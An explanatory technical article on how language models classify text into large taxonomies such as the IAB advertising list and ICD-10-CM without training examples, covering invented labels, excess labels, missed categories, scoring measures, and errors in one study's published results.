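# Invented, excess and missed categories when language models classify text into large taxonomies without training examples

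## How a language model assigns a text to a taxonomy

Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one or more categories from a predefined list. Long lists are usually organised as a taxonomy, a set of categories arranged in levels from broad to narrow. Advertisers use taxonomies to sort web pages, hospitals to sort diagnoses, libraries to sort books and statistical offices to sort jobs. People still do much of this work by hand. A large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next, can attempt it from written instructions alone, with no labelled examples in the prompt and no training on the task. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

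In *IAB Content Taxonomy 3.0*, which sorts web content for advertisers, Automotive contains Auto Body Styles, which contains Sedan, Coupe, Minivan and others. Each level is called a tier. Automotive is at tier 1, the broadest, and Sedan is at tier 3. Sedan is a leaf because it contains no narrower category. Every entry in the taxonomy, broad or narrow, is a category. A label is any name or code that a person or model attaches to a text, whether or not the taxonomy contains it.

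### Four taxonomies and who relies on them

The advertising taxonomy comes from IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for digital advertising. IAB Tech Lab (2020) released version 2.2 to give publishers and outside verifiers a common language for describing a page, so that advertisers can decide whether their ads belong on it. That version added 11 "sensitive topic" categories, including terrorism. *Order from Chaos* (Kamen, 2025) counts 690 general-purpose categories in four tiers and reports that hundreds of publishers, advertisers and technology companies use them. Several versions are in use at once, so whether a label is valid depends on the version. Google supports 2.2 in Ad Manager, its system for selling advertising space, while IAB Tech Lab (2024) was still helping companies move off the deprecated version 1.0. Mixpeek's *Taxonomy as Infrastructure* counts 704 categories in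 the current version, 3.1.

Medical coding uses a list about a hundred times as long. The list, ICD-10-CM, is the American clinical version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and it is used for patient care, billing, research and public health reporting (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*). Two US federal agencies, CMS and NCHS, set out the coding rules in *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), and American law requires coders to follow them. A code has three to seven characters, and each extra character generally narrows the diagnosis. E11.9, for instance, is type 2 diabetes without complications. Coders may report only complete codes, never the broader headings above them, so only the taxonomy's leaves are valid answers. (The guidelines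 use "category" only for the three-character headings, which is narrower than its general meaning.) "Other" codes cover conditions that have no code of their own, and "unspecified" codes cover records with too little detail to support a precise one.

HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* counts 74,879 billable codes in the release that took effect on October 1, 2026. That release added 190 codes and deleted 30, according to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*.

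Library vocabularies are larger still. According to Dublin Core's *Library of Congress Subject Headings*, the Library of Congress has maintained its subject headings since 1898, virtually every academic and research library in the United States uses them, and no other general-purpose system of subject headings is larger. The current edition, the 47th, uses data that the library selected in April 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *About LCSH*. The structure is less tidy than an advertiser's four tiers, because headings point to broader, narrower and related headings, and cataloguers can extend many of them with standard subdivisions for place, period or form. A subject string can therefore be valid without appearing in the printed list, which makes it harder to test whether a model has invented one.

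The German counterpart is the Gemeinsame Normdatei, or GND, which libraries across the German-speaking countries share. *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) drew 204,739 subject terms from it for a competition in automatic subject tagging. The records came from the German national library for science and technology, which adds about 15,000 titles a month and employs 17 specialists to assign their subjects.

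Of the four taxonomies in everyday use, occupation codes are the second smallest, after the advertising list. Researchers, governments and businesses use them to turn job postings, résumés and survey answers into statistics. *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification* (Achananuparp and Lim, 2025) uses O\*NET-SOC, an extension of the US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) with five levels and 1,016 specific occupations. Data Scientists have the code 15-2051.00. The first two digits give the major group, and longer prefixes give the minor group (15-2), the broad occupation (15-205) and the detailed occupation (15-2051). A wrong code can therefore be partly right, as 15-2099.00 would be for a data scientist, because it is in the correct minor group. Many other countries code jobs by the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO),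 which is nested in a similar way.

### One correct category or several

In some tasks, each text has exactly one correct category. A survey respondent's main job gets one occupation code, and a benchmark of scientific abstracts may record one field for each abstract. In other tasks, a text can belong to several categories. Kamen's annotators gave each news text one or more IAB categories, from whichever tiers fit. In the GND records, subject librarians assigned three or four terms on average, but one book had 39.

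When several categories may apply, the model must also choose how many to assign, which can depend on the taxonomy's rules as well as the text's meaning. In medical coding, dementia in Parkinson's disease takes two codes, the underlying disease first and the dementia second. Hou and colleagues give high blood pressure with chronic kidney disease as an example that takes one combined code, I12.9, so coding the two conditions separately is an error even though the patient has both. CMS and NCHS also mark pairs of codes that coders should not normally use together.

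### Scoring a list and writing an answer

Before language models, the usual tool for this work was a trained classifier. Its builders fix the list of categories, then use texts labelled by experts to train it to score every category for any new text. If only one category can be correct, the classifier returns the one with the highest score. If several may apply, it returns every category that scores above a threshold, or a set number of the highest-scoring ones. A classifier built for 690 categories produces 690 scores and cannot return a category outside that list.

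Annif, an open-source toolkit from the National Library of Finland, includes several such methods. A library trains it on its own vocabulary and past records, and the national libraries of Sweden and Germany have adopted it. The approach needs many labelled examples, and Yoshimura and Kashima (2025), in *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, point out that examples per category become scarcer as the number of categories grows. Hou and colleagues mention one earlier medical classifier that covered about 8,900 codes and another that covered the 50 most frequent, out of more than 74,000. Such a classifier returns only codes on its list, so it always misses real codes that its builders left out.

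A language model has no list of categories built into it. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary of tokens serves every kind of writing. At each step the model computes a probability for every token, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Software picks one token, adds it to the answer and repeats the step. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

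P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this expression restricts the answer to categories in the taxonomy. The taxonomy can affect the answer only if it is included in the prompt, or if it was in the training data and so influenced the probabilities. The model can therefore produce a category that does not exist, even when every step in generating it is likely.

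The blog post *hypothetical classifications* (2026) gives an example in which a model classifies a furniture shop search, "brown coffee table", without seeing the list of permitted categories. The shop's own path for this product is Furniture > Living Room Furniture > Coffee Tables & End Tables > Coffee Tables. According to the post, a typical answer is Furniture > Living Room > Tables > Coffee. Any shopper would understand that answer, but a database search that requires an exact match would find nothing.

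An engineer can close this gap by blocking every token that would lead away from an existing category, a technique called constrained decoding. Without it, the model returns a string that a second program has to turn into categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents with sixteen categories, uses a program that converts the reply to lower case, replaces spaces with underscores and looks for a matching category name. Replies that name no category count as errors. Yoshimura and Kashima likewise strip some symbols and ignore capitals before matching. The performance researchers report for a model therefore depends on the prompt and the matching rule as well as the model.

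A trained classifier scores even the categories it rejects, so its operator can raise the threshold to get fewer labels. A language model's ordinary written answer contains no scores for the categories it leaves out, so an operator who wants fewer labels has to ask for fewer in the prompt or add another step.

### A taxonomy in the prompt and a taxonomy from memory

Later results depend heavily on whether the prompt shows the taxonomy. Kamen's prompt lists the permitted categories, asks for only a comma-separated list of categories, forbids any others, and tells the model to answer "None" if nothing fits. The last instruction lets the model abstain, unlike a classifier that always returns its top-scoring category. With the list in the prompt, the model has to match the text to the right names and copy them correctly.

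A prompt can list the categories without specifying what belongs in each one. The RVL-CDIP audit separates these two kinds of information by using three versions of one prompt. The first gives only the sixteen category names. The second adds dictionary definitions written without reference to the documents. The third describes what the benchmark's annotators actually filed under each name. For example, "budget" includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which few people would guess from the word. All three versions are zero-shot because none includes a labelled document, but they give the model very different amounts of information.

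Large taxonomies are hard to fit in a prompt. Hou and colleagues note that limits on prompt length keep out the full set of ICD-10 codes. If each code and its description took fifteen tokens, the 74,260 codes in that study would take about 1.1 million. Even if a model accepted prompts that long, the user would have to send the whole list with every patient note, and commercial providers charge by the token. So in medicine a model often has to produce codes from what it learned in training, without seeing the list.

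A model's memory of a taxonomy can be unreliable. Achananuparp and Lim observe that training data may contain only parts of an occupational taxonomy, and that coverage differs between models. They test separately what a model can reproduce and what it can recognize. In complete recall, the model receives a title such as Data Scientists and must write the eight-digit code. In partial recall, it also receives the first half of the code as a hint. In recognition, it chooses among five options: the correct one, two wrong ones from the same major group, and two from other groups. Recall here means remembering, not the classification metric of the same name, which is the share of expert labels that a system finds.

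Even a model that had memorised an entire taxonomy would become out of date when the taxonomy was revised. A model whose training ended before the October 2026 release of ICD-10-CM was not trained on a list that includes the 190 new codes, and it may still output the 30 deleted ones.

Some methods fall between these two situations. Candidate retrieval first searches the taxonomy for likely categories and shows the model only those. In the GND competition, the DNB-AI team reversed this order. Several language models wrote free keywords, and a separate program replaced each keyword with the GND term closest in meaning. The prompts contained 8 to 12 examples, so the system was not zero-shot, but it shows that a model can help choose a category without having to name one correctly.

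### Three prompt layouts

A prompt that shows the taxonomy can lay it out in different ways. Yoshimura and Kashima compare three layouts on two collections of texts. The taxonomy for scientific abstracts has 7 fields at tier 1 and 136 narrower topics at tier 2. The taxonomy for Amazon product reviews has three tiers, with 6, 62 and 309 categories.

The simplest prompt lists every leaf but no broader categories, and the model chooses one leaf. A program then finds the broader categories by tracing that leaf up the taxonomy. This suits a taxonomy like ICD-10-CM, where only leaves are valid answers, but the model cannot choose a broad category when a text is too general for any leaf. Without its parent category, a leaf name may also be ambiguous.

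Writing out the full path restores that context. Each candidate becomes a line such as "Medical Sciences > Alzheimer's Disease", and the model returns the whole line. This makes the prompt longer, because every line repeats the names above the leaf. It also gives the answer more parts that the model can get wrong. A model might join a real field to a real topic from a different field, such as "Medical Sciences > computer-aided design", and produce a path that isn't in the taxonomy.

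The other option is to classify the text one tier at a time. The first prompt lists only the tier 1 categories, and the model picks one. The next prompt lists the children of that category, and so on down to a leaf. For the product reviews, this replaces one list of 309 names with three shorter lists, the first with 6 names and the next two with about 10 and about 5 on average. Each text then needs three calls to the model, and if the model picks the wrong tier 1 category, it can't reach the correct leaf.

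The descent also needs a rule for answers that match none of the candidates, because the next prompt depends on the answer. Yoshimura and Kashima take the candidate with the smallest Levenshtein distance from the answer, meaning the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. The rule harmlessly corrects "Computer Sciences" to "Computer Science", which is one deletion away. But it also picks a candidate when the answer resembles none of them, and the descent then continues from a category that the model did not choose.

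Kamen also worked down the IAB taxonomy tier by tier, using a prompt that let the model choose several categories at once. The model could therefore follow more than one branch for the same text, and could assign it both a broad category and a narrower one beneath it.

### The three failures

Researchers judge all these systems against expert labels, the categories that human specialists assigned to the same texts. An invented label is a name or code that matches no category in the taxonomy. Many studies call it a hallucination, and a trained classifier cannot produce one. Category inflation means assigning more labels to a text than the experts did. Inconsistent recall means that the share of expert labels found varies with the model, run or prompt, so an applicable category may appear in one answer and be missing from the next.

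## How invented, excess and missed labels are measured

Suppose an article describes a surfing holiday, and the taxonomy has two branches. One runs from Sports through Water Sports to Surfing, the other from Travel to Beach Travel. Experts file the article under Surfing and Beach Travel. A language model returns five labels: Sports, Water Sports, Surfing, Travel and Surf Culture. The model invented Surf Culture, which is not in the taxonomy. It also returned more labels than the experts did, and it missed Beach Travel.

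### Counting right, wrong and missing labels

Most scores start from three counts. True positives (TP) are labels that both the model and the experts assigned, here only Surfing. False positives (FP) are labels that only the model assigned, here Sports, Water Sports, Travel and Surf Culture. False negatives (FN) are categories that only the experts assigned, here Beach Travel.

Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the experts' labels that the model found. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, stays close to the lower one, so a model can't get a high F1 by listing half the taxonomy. Set accuracy is the number of right labels divided by the number of distinct labels used by the model or the experts. For the advertising study, Kamen added the hallucination ratio, which is the share of the model's labels that match no category, and the inflation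 ratio, which compares the number of labels the model gave with the number the experts gave.

| Measure | Formula | Surfing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 |
| Set accuracy | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Hallucination ratio | invented labels / all the model's labels | 1/5 = 0.20 |
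| Inflation ratio | model's labels / expert labels | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| Inflation ratio after parent exclusion | model's labels without redundant parents / expert labels | 3/2 = 1.5 |

The last row uses the parent exclusion rule, which drops a broad category from the count when the model also assigned a narrower one beneath it. Surfing implies Water Sports and Sports, so the rule drops both. It keeps Travel because the model assigned nothing beneath it. The original answer had three more labels than the experts' answer, and two of those three were the broader categories above Surfing.

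Kamen's formula applies parent exclusion only to the model's labels, which can make a perfect answer look like a serious shortfall. Suppose the experts had written out both branches in full, five categories in all, and the model had returned the same five. Parent exclusion would cut the model's list to Surfing and Beach Travel, and the ratio would be 2/5, or 0.4. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, avoid this problem by pruning both lists.

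For a single text, set accuracy equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it ranks any two answers in the same order as F1 does. It can never be higher than F1, and average set accuracy can never be higher than average F1 over the same texts. Kamen's average accuracy is higher than the average F1 for six of the ten models, so at least one of those sets of averages can't come from the stated formulas.

Measuring inconsistent recall requires more than one answer, so researchers compute recall separately for each model, run, prompt or category and look at the spread. For example, if a second run on the surfing article returned both Surfing and Beach Travel, recall would rise from 0.5 to 1.0 even though the text and taxonomy were the same.

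### What the two ratios leave out

A hallucination ratio of zero means only that every label exists. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave several language models tools for searching the official ICD-10-CM reference lists. Their software rejected any code that the model had not found in a search, so the models could not submit invented codes. Yet only 56% of the codes that Claude Opus 4.6 submitted matched the hospital's own coding, and only 36% did for Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2.5. The rest were real codes that the hospital's coders had not assigned.

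The hallucination ratio also depends on how many valid labels the model returns. If the model had left out Sports and Water Sports, the ratio would have risen from 0.20 (one invented label in five) to 0.33 (one in three). A model that adds valid broad categories to its answers therefore appears to invent less than a model that invents just as many labels but leaves those categories out.

Some studies remove invented labels before scoring. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, discard malformed and invalid codes and merge duplicates, then calculate precision on the remaining codes. That rule would remove Surf Culture from the surfing answer and raise its precision from 0.20 to 0.25. Kamen's definition counts an invented label as a false positive, so precision from the two studies would not be comparable even if they had used the same texts.

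The inflation ratio compares only the number of labels. If the model had filed the surfing article under Sedan and Coupe, the ratio would be a perfect 1.0 even though both labels were wrong. Averages can also mislead, because a model that gives half as many labels as the experts on one text and one and a half times as many on the next averages 1.0.

When a model abstains by answering that nothing fits, precision and the hallucination ratio both become zero divided by zero, because the model has assigned no labels. The evaluator then has to decide how to score the answer. Wang and colleagues, who use F1 as a reward when training models, set it to zero for any response without a valid list of codes. Leaving abstentions out of the average would inflate the score of a model that abstains whenever a text is hard.

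### Credit for the right branch

Ordinary precision gives Travel no more credit than Sedan for an article about a beach holiday if neither is a reference label. Experts could instead grade how well each label fits, but they would have to grade every new answer. Hierarchical measures use the taxonomy to give partial credit. Kosmopoulos and colleagues explain that filing a music document under food is a worse mistake than filing a progressive rock document under alternative rock.

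The usual method adds every ancestor of every label to both sets, then calculates precision and recall as before. Write L⁺ for the model's labels with their ancestors and E⁺ for the experts' labels with theirs:

hierarchical precision = (number of labels in both L⁺ and E⁺) / (number in L⁺)

hierarchical recall = (number of labels in both L⁺ and E⁺) / (number in E⁺)

The experts' set grows from two categories to five: Sports, Water Sports, Surfing, Travel and Beach Travel. The model's set stays at five because it already included every ancestor. Four categories appear in both sets, so hierarchical precision and recall are each 4/5, or 0.8.

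Precision rose from 0.2 to 0.8 only because the parents of the experts' categories were written out. The model's answer did not change. More generally, Plaud, Labeau and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* that hierarchical F1 and ordinary F1 are equal if the expert labels and every prediction include all their ancestors. So a large gap between the two scores can come from how annotators record parent categories as much as from the model's near misses.

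Here are five possible answers for the surfing article, which the experts labeled Surfing and Beach Travel. The inflation ratios are calculated before parent exclusion.

| Model's answer | Hallucination ratio | Inflation ratio | Precision | Recall | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Water Sports, Surfing, Travel, Surf Culture | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
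| Surfing, Travel, Surf Culture | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Surfing | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Water Sports, Travel | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Sedan, Coupe | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two answers have the same hierarchical scores because the calculation adds back any parents the model left out. Hierarchical scores therefore can't detect the inflation that parent exclusion removes. "Surfing" and "Water Sports, Travel" also tie, although only the first contains a category the experts chose. An advertiser who wants surfing articles would find this one only if it were labeled "Surfing".

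Adding ancestors can hide excess labels within a family too. Falis, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *CoPHE*, give an example from ICD-9, the predecessor of ICD-10. The experts assign three codes under heading 364, and a model assigns four, only one of which is exactly right. Once the ancestors are added, heading 364 appears once on each side and counts as a perfect match. CoPHE instead counts how many codes fall under each heading. For *m* codes from the model and *e* from the experts:

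TP = min(m, e), FP = max(m − e, 0), FN = max(e − m, 0)

With four predicted codes and three true ones, that gives three true positives and one false positive, so precision at that heading drops from 100% to 75%. The count matters because some neighbouring codes exclude each other. For example, a patient can have at most one of the ICD-9 codes for malignant, benign and unspecified hypertension. When Falis and colleagues rescored three trained classifiers on the 50 most frequent codes, CoPHE's F1 was 0.9 to 2.0 points below the ordinary hierarchical F1, and the classifiers ranked in the same order. *CoPHE* predates the use of large language models for this task, but *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) applies both calculations to one.

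Categories near the top of a taxonomy are easy to get right, so including them can also inflate scores. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026), which scores models on biological classification, leaves out kingdom and phylum because every organism in its data shares them. Kosmopoulos and colleagues offer a more general solution by linking each label to the nearest label in the other set and adding ancestors only up to the lowest point where the two branches meet. In the surfing example, this leaves Surfing, Beach Travel and Travel in the experts' set, and Surfing, Travel and Surf Culture in the model's. Precision and recall are both 2/3, down from 0.8 with all ancestors included.

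Another family of measures pairs predicted labels with correct ones and counts the steps between them in the taxonomy. In one version, each label can have only one partner, and a label without a partner adds a fixed penalty, which Kosmopoulos and colleagues set at 5 in their examples. Surfing pairs with itself and adds 0, while Travel pairs with Beach Travel and adds 1. Sports, Water Sports and Surf Culture have no partners and add 5 each, so the total is 16. Without the redundant parents, Sports and Water Sports, it would be 6. This measure therefore gives a large penalty to labels that the ancestor method does not penalize at all.

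*Hierarchical confusion matrix for classification performance evaluation* (2023) reports no consensus on which measure to prefer, though hierarchical precision, recall and F1 appear often in recent work. When Kosmopoulos and colleagues rescored the entries to two competitions in large-scale text classification, the ranking of the systems depended on the measure.

### Near misses among medical codes

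In ICD-10-CM, the characters of a code largely record its place in the taxonomy, so comparing the opening characters of two codes can serve as a hierarchical measure. For example, M25.561 (pain in the right knee) and M25.562 (pain in the left knee) differ only in the last character. If a model predicts one instead of the other, an exact comparison counts a complete miss, while a prefix comparison gives credit for the shared M25.56.

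Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, used such measures to find how far wrong codes lie from right ones. They assembled 207 notes from outpatient visits. Two experts coded each note, and disagreements went to arbitration. The researchers then gave twelve language models a short prompt that asked for ICD-10-CM codes without listing them, and scored the answers on 120 of the notes. Prefix-1 match accepts a code that agrees with the expert code down to one step above the leaf, and prefix-2 match accepts one that agrees down to two steps above it. The prefix overlap ratio gives partial credit for the part of the branch that the two codes share.

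| System | Exact F1 | Prefix-1 F1 | Prefix-2 F1 | Prefix overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 43.0 | 49.6 | 53.8 | 63.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 51.3 | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35.3 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| PLM-ICD, a trained classifier | 24.8 | 35.0 | 38.4 | 50.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that near misses account for a substantial part of the errors. They found that most near misses occur at the leaf or one level above it, where codes distinguish left from right, or a disease with complications from the same disease without them. The table suggests that near misses account for a moderate share of the shortfall, roughly a fifth. Ignoring errors in the last two levels raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 11 of the 57 points that separate its exact score from a perfect one, and the share is similar for the other three systems. Most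 of the shortfall must therefore come from wrong codes further away in the taxonomy, missed codes and excess codes.

The same study tested whether a second step could correct the near misses. For each code that a model proposed, a program collected its siblings, its cousins and codes linked to it in the official index. A language model then read the descriptions and chose the best fit for the note. This raised Claude 3 Haiku's exact F1 from 41.6 to 47.2. Perfect choices would have raised it to 54.1, which is very close to the model's prefix-2 score, so the two methods give similar estimates of how much near misses lower exact F1. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 55.6 with a more detailed prompt, and the second step didn't improve it. Perfect choices would have raised that score to 66.4, because the lists contained correct codes that the model didn't pick.

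Researchers also use graded scales. *Dr. Assistant* (2026), which covers a language model for diagnostic questioning, gives a predicted code 1.0 for an exact match, 0.8 if the first four characters match, 0.6 for the first three, 0.4 for the same block of codes and 0.2 for the same first letter. Each predicted code is scored against the most similar expert code, and precision is the average of these scores. Several predictions can therefore earn credit from the same expert code. A model that listed five variants of a patient's asthma would score at least 0.6 on each, so this form of precision does little to penalize excess codes.

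Distance in the taxonomy is also an imperfect guide to how serious a mistake is. I11.0 and I11.9 are siblings, but the first means hypertensive heart disease with heart failure and the second means the same disease without it. An insurer would not regard these as nearly the same diagnosis. Conditions that belong together can also be far apart. *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, and the fluid buildup it causes there. The coding rules require both codes, but one is in the chapter on tumours and the other is in the chapter on respiratory diseases. Yuan and colleagues saw models add a code for difficulty walking when the note already gave a displaced spinal disc as the cause. A prefix measure gives that extra code no credit, even though the model read the note correctly and broke only a coding rule.

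### Averages over texts and over labels

Researchers calculate a single score for a whole test set in at least three ways. Kamen scores each text and takes the mean over texts. Pooled scores, usually called micro scores, are calculated by adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all the texts, then computing precision, recall and F1 once from the totals. Per-label scores are the mean of the F1 scores for each category. The term "macro" is ambiguous because Kamen uses it for the mean over texts, while Wang and colleagues use it for the mean over labels.

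Pooling gives more weight to texts with many labels. If a model finds the only expert category on one text and none of the nine on another, its mean recall per text is 0.5, but its pooled recall is 1/10. Per-label averages differ more from pooled and per-text averages when a few categories are very common. Suppose 100 articles have one expert category each, with 98 labeled Surfing, one Beach Travel and one Sedan. A program that assigns Surfing to every article gets an F1 of 0.98, whether the average is pooled or per text. Its mean F1 per label is 0.33, because it scores zero on two of the three categories.

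Medical coding has many rare categories and shows a gap of similar size. Cheng and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on hospital records that use 16,155 different codes. Its pooled F1 was 59.5 and its per-label F1 was 12.2 on the same predictions. A hospital that wants most of its routine coding done might use the pooled score, but a researcher looking for cases of an uncommon disease should use the per-label score.

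Yock and colleagues compute separate pooled scores for rare, uncommon and common codes. They group each missed code by how often it appears in the training records, and each false positive by how often the wrongly predicted code appears there. On common codes, PLM-ICD scored 0.66, higher than every language model. On rare codes it scored 0.23, while CodeSeeker, a fixed sequence of steps run with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.56. Common codes dominate ordinary hospital records, so a single pooled score on those records would have favoured PLM-ICD without showing that it did worse than CodeSeeker on rare codes.

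### When a different spelling counts as an invention

The number of inventions also depends on the matching rule. If the model had written "Watersports" as one word, a program that requires identical strings would count two inventions in the surfing answer, giving a hallucination ratio of 0.4. If the program first converted everything to lower case and removed the spaces, "Watersports" would match and the ratio would stay at 0.2.

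The nearest-name rule that Yoshimura and Kashima use in their tier-by-tier search can remove all inventions. Applied to the surfing answer, it would change Surf Culture to Surfing, the closest of the five categories at eight edits away. Surfing is already on the list, so the program would merge the two and report no inventions. The model's output would be the same in all three cases. Kamen converts answers to the taxonomy's names before counting, so that study's hallucination ratios cover only the labels that remained after conversion.

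A similar choice arises when the model writes a whole path. In Yoshimura and Kashima's test on 1,800 scientific abstracts, the model given the zero-shot prompt with full paths chose the right broad field for 62.7% of abstracts, and the right topic for 60.1% of those. It therefore got both right for 37.7% of all abstracts. But it got the topic right for 40.1%, so in the remaining 2.4%, about 43 abstracts, it must have attached the correct topic to the wrong field. Those paths do not exist in the taxonomy unless the same topic name occurs under two fields. A program that checks each tier separately counts the topics as correct, while one that checks the whole path counts the paths as invented.

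## What ten models did on an advertising taxonomy

Kamen gave ten language models the same 8,660 texts and the same prompt, then compared their answers with expert labels from version 2.2 of the IAB taxonomy. The texts came from open news collections, and the experts had assigned an average of 4.01 categories to each. The models were Claude 3.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash (Google), LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3.3 70B (Meta), GPT OSS-20B and GPT OSS-120B (OpenAI), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek), Grok (xAI) and one from Mistral. Numbers such as 8B and 120B are model sizes in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Kamen calls the Mistral model "Mistral-Large-Latest Nano" and a follow-up paper calls it "Nemo", so it is unclear which model the study tested.

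### What the prompt asked for

The prompt encourages long answers. It includes the instruction "If the text fits multiple categories, output them", with no maximum, no mention that the experts usually chose about four, and no instruction to leave out a broad category when a narrower one applies. The experts used a stricter standard, choosing the categories they judged "to best represent" each text. A model could follow the prompt correctly by listing every category a text touches on and still lose precision. Some of the excess labels must therefore come from the instructions, but Kamen tested only one prompt, so the study can't show how many.

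It is also unclear how the prompts presented the taxonomy. Kamen describes moving down through the four tiers with a new prompt at each, but prints a single template with space for one list of categories. The same template could be used at every tier with a different list. In that case, the number of labels would depend on whether the software kept the broad answers from the early prompts, and Kamen doesn't say whether it did.

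The study includes thousands of extra runs with different settings for randomness and answer length. Kamen reports negligible changes in quality but gives no figures, so each model has one published score and no measure of how much its answers vary between runs.

### Labels, precision and recall

The table lists the models from the fewest labels per text to the most. Kamen does not publish an inflation ratio for each model, so the third column shows the model's average number of labels divided by the experts' average of 4.01.

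| Model | Labels per text | Relative to experts | Invented labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | Set accuracy as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.02 | 1.25 | 2.2% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Grok | 5.23 | 1.30 | 1.0% | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GPT OSS-120B | 5.36 | 1.34 | 0.7% | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT OSS-20B | 5.41 | 1.35 | 1.3% | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
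| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.73 | 1.43 | 2.1% | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 6.21 | 1.55 | 1.1% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.32 | 1.58 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 7.08 | 1.77 | 5.4% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Mistral | 8.81 | 2.20 | 1.6% | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 10.51 | 2.62 | 5.9% | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Every model gave more labels than the experts, and more than half of each model's labels were wrong by the experts' standard. Few of the wrong labels were invented; the rest were real IAB categories that the experts had not chosen. About 53% of GPT OSS-120B's labels were wrong, but only 0.7% of all its labels were invented, or roughly one in 75 of the wrong ones. Even LLaMA 3.3 70B, the worst model on this measure, invented only about a tenth of its wrong labels.

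Deleting the invented categories therefore changes little. It would remove 4 labels per 100 texts for GPT OSS-120B and about 60 per 100 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Kamen reports that this filtering improved the scores only slightly.

Some invented categories may also come from the answer format. The prompt requires commas between categories, but *IAB Content Taxonomy 2.2* contains names such as "Ear, Nose and Throat Conditions". A program that split the answer at every comma would turn that correct label into two invented ones. Kamen doesn't explain how the software handled such names, but they are too rare to affect the totals much.

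Models that gave more labels per text almost always had higher recall. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave five labels per text and found 64% of the experts' categories, while LLaMA 3.3 70B gave more than ten and found 87%. The clear exception is LLaMA 3 8B, which gave seven labels per text and had the lowest recall. Among the other models, much of the difference in recall may reflect how many categories each one lists rather than how well it understands the text. Precision was between 45% and 47% for the seven models that gave the fewest labels and lower for the other three.

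F1 varied much less than recall, with nine of the ten models scoring between 0.47 and 0.55. LLaMA 3.3 70B beat the older and smaller LLaMA 3 8B by 12 points, but GPT OSS-120B beat the smaller GPT OSS-20B by only one.

### Errors in the published figures

The abstract of Kamen's paper mislabels four measures of spread as average scores of 34% for accuracy, 42% for precision, 45% for recall and 41% for F1. Each figure is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the worst model's score. For recall, that is (0.87 − 0.60) / 0.60 = 0.45. The body of the paper uses the same four numbers to describe how much the scores "varied".

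| Measure | "Average" in the abstract | (Best − worst) / worst | Mean of the ten published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set accuracy | 34% | 0.14 / 0.41 = 34% | 50% |
| Precision | 42% | 0.14 / 0.33 = 42% | 43% |
| Recall | 45% | 0.27 / 0.60 = 45% | 73% |
| F1 | 41% | 0.16 / 0.39 = 41% | 50% |

The error matters most for recall, because a reader of the abstract would conclude that the models missed more than half of the experts' categories, when on average they missed about a quarter.

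Other percentages in the paper have similar problems. Kamen writes that the hallucination ratio "varies at 843%" and the inflation ratio at 209%. The first figure is the highest rate of invention divided by the lowest (5.9 / 0.7). The second is the longest average answer divided by the shortest (10.51 / 5.02), so it compares two models with each other, not with the experts. Kamen also puts GPT OSS-120B's rate of invention about 40% below Grok's, but Grok's rate is 1.0% and GPT OSS-120B's is 0.7%, which is 30% lower.

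The set accuracy column has a more serious fault. Set accuracy penalizes missed categories as well as incorrect ones, so it can never exceed precision, but it's higher than precision for all ten models in Kamen's table. The software must have calculated some other measure, which the paper doesn't define.

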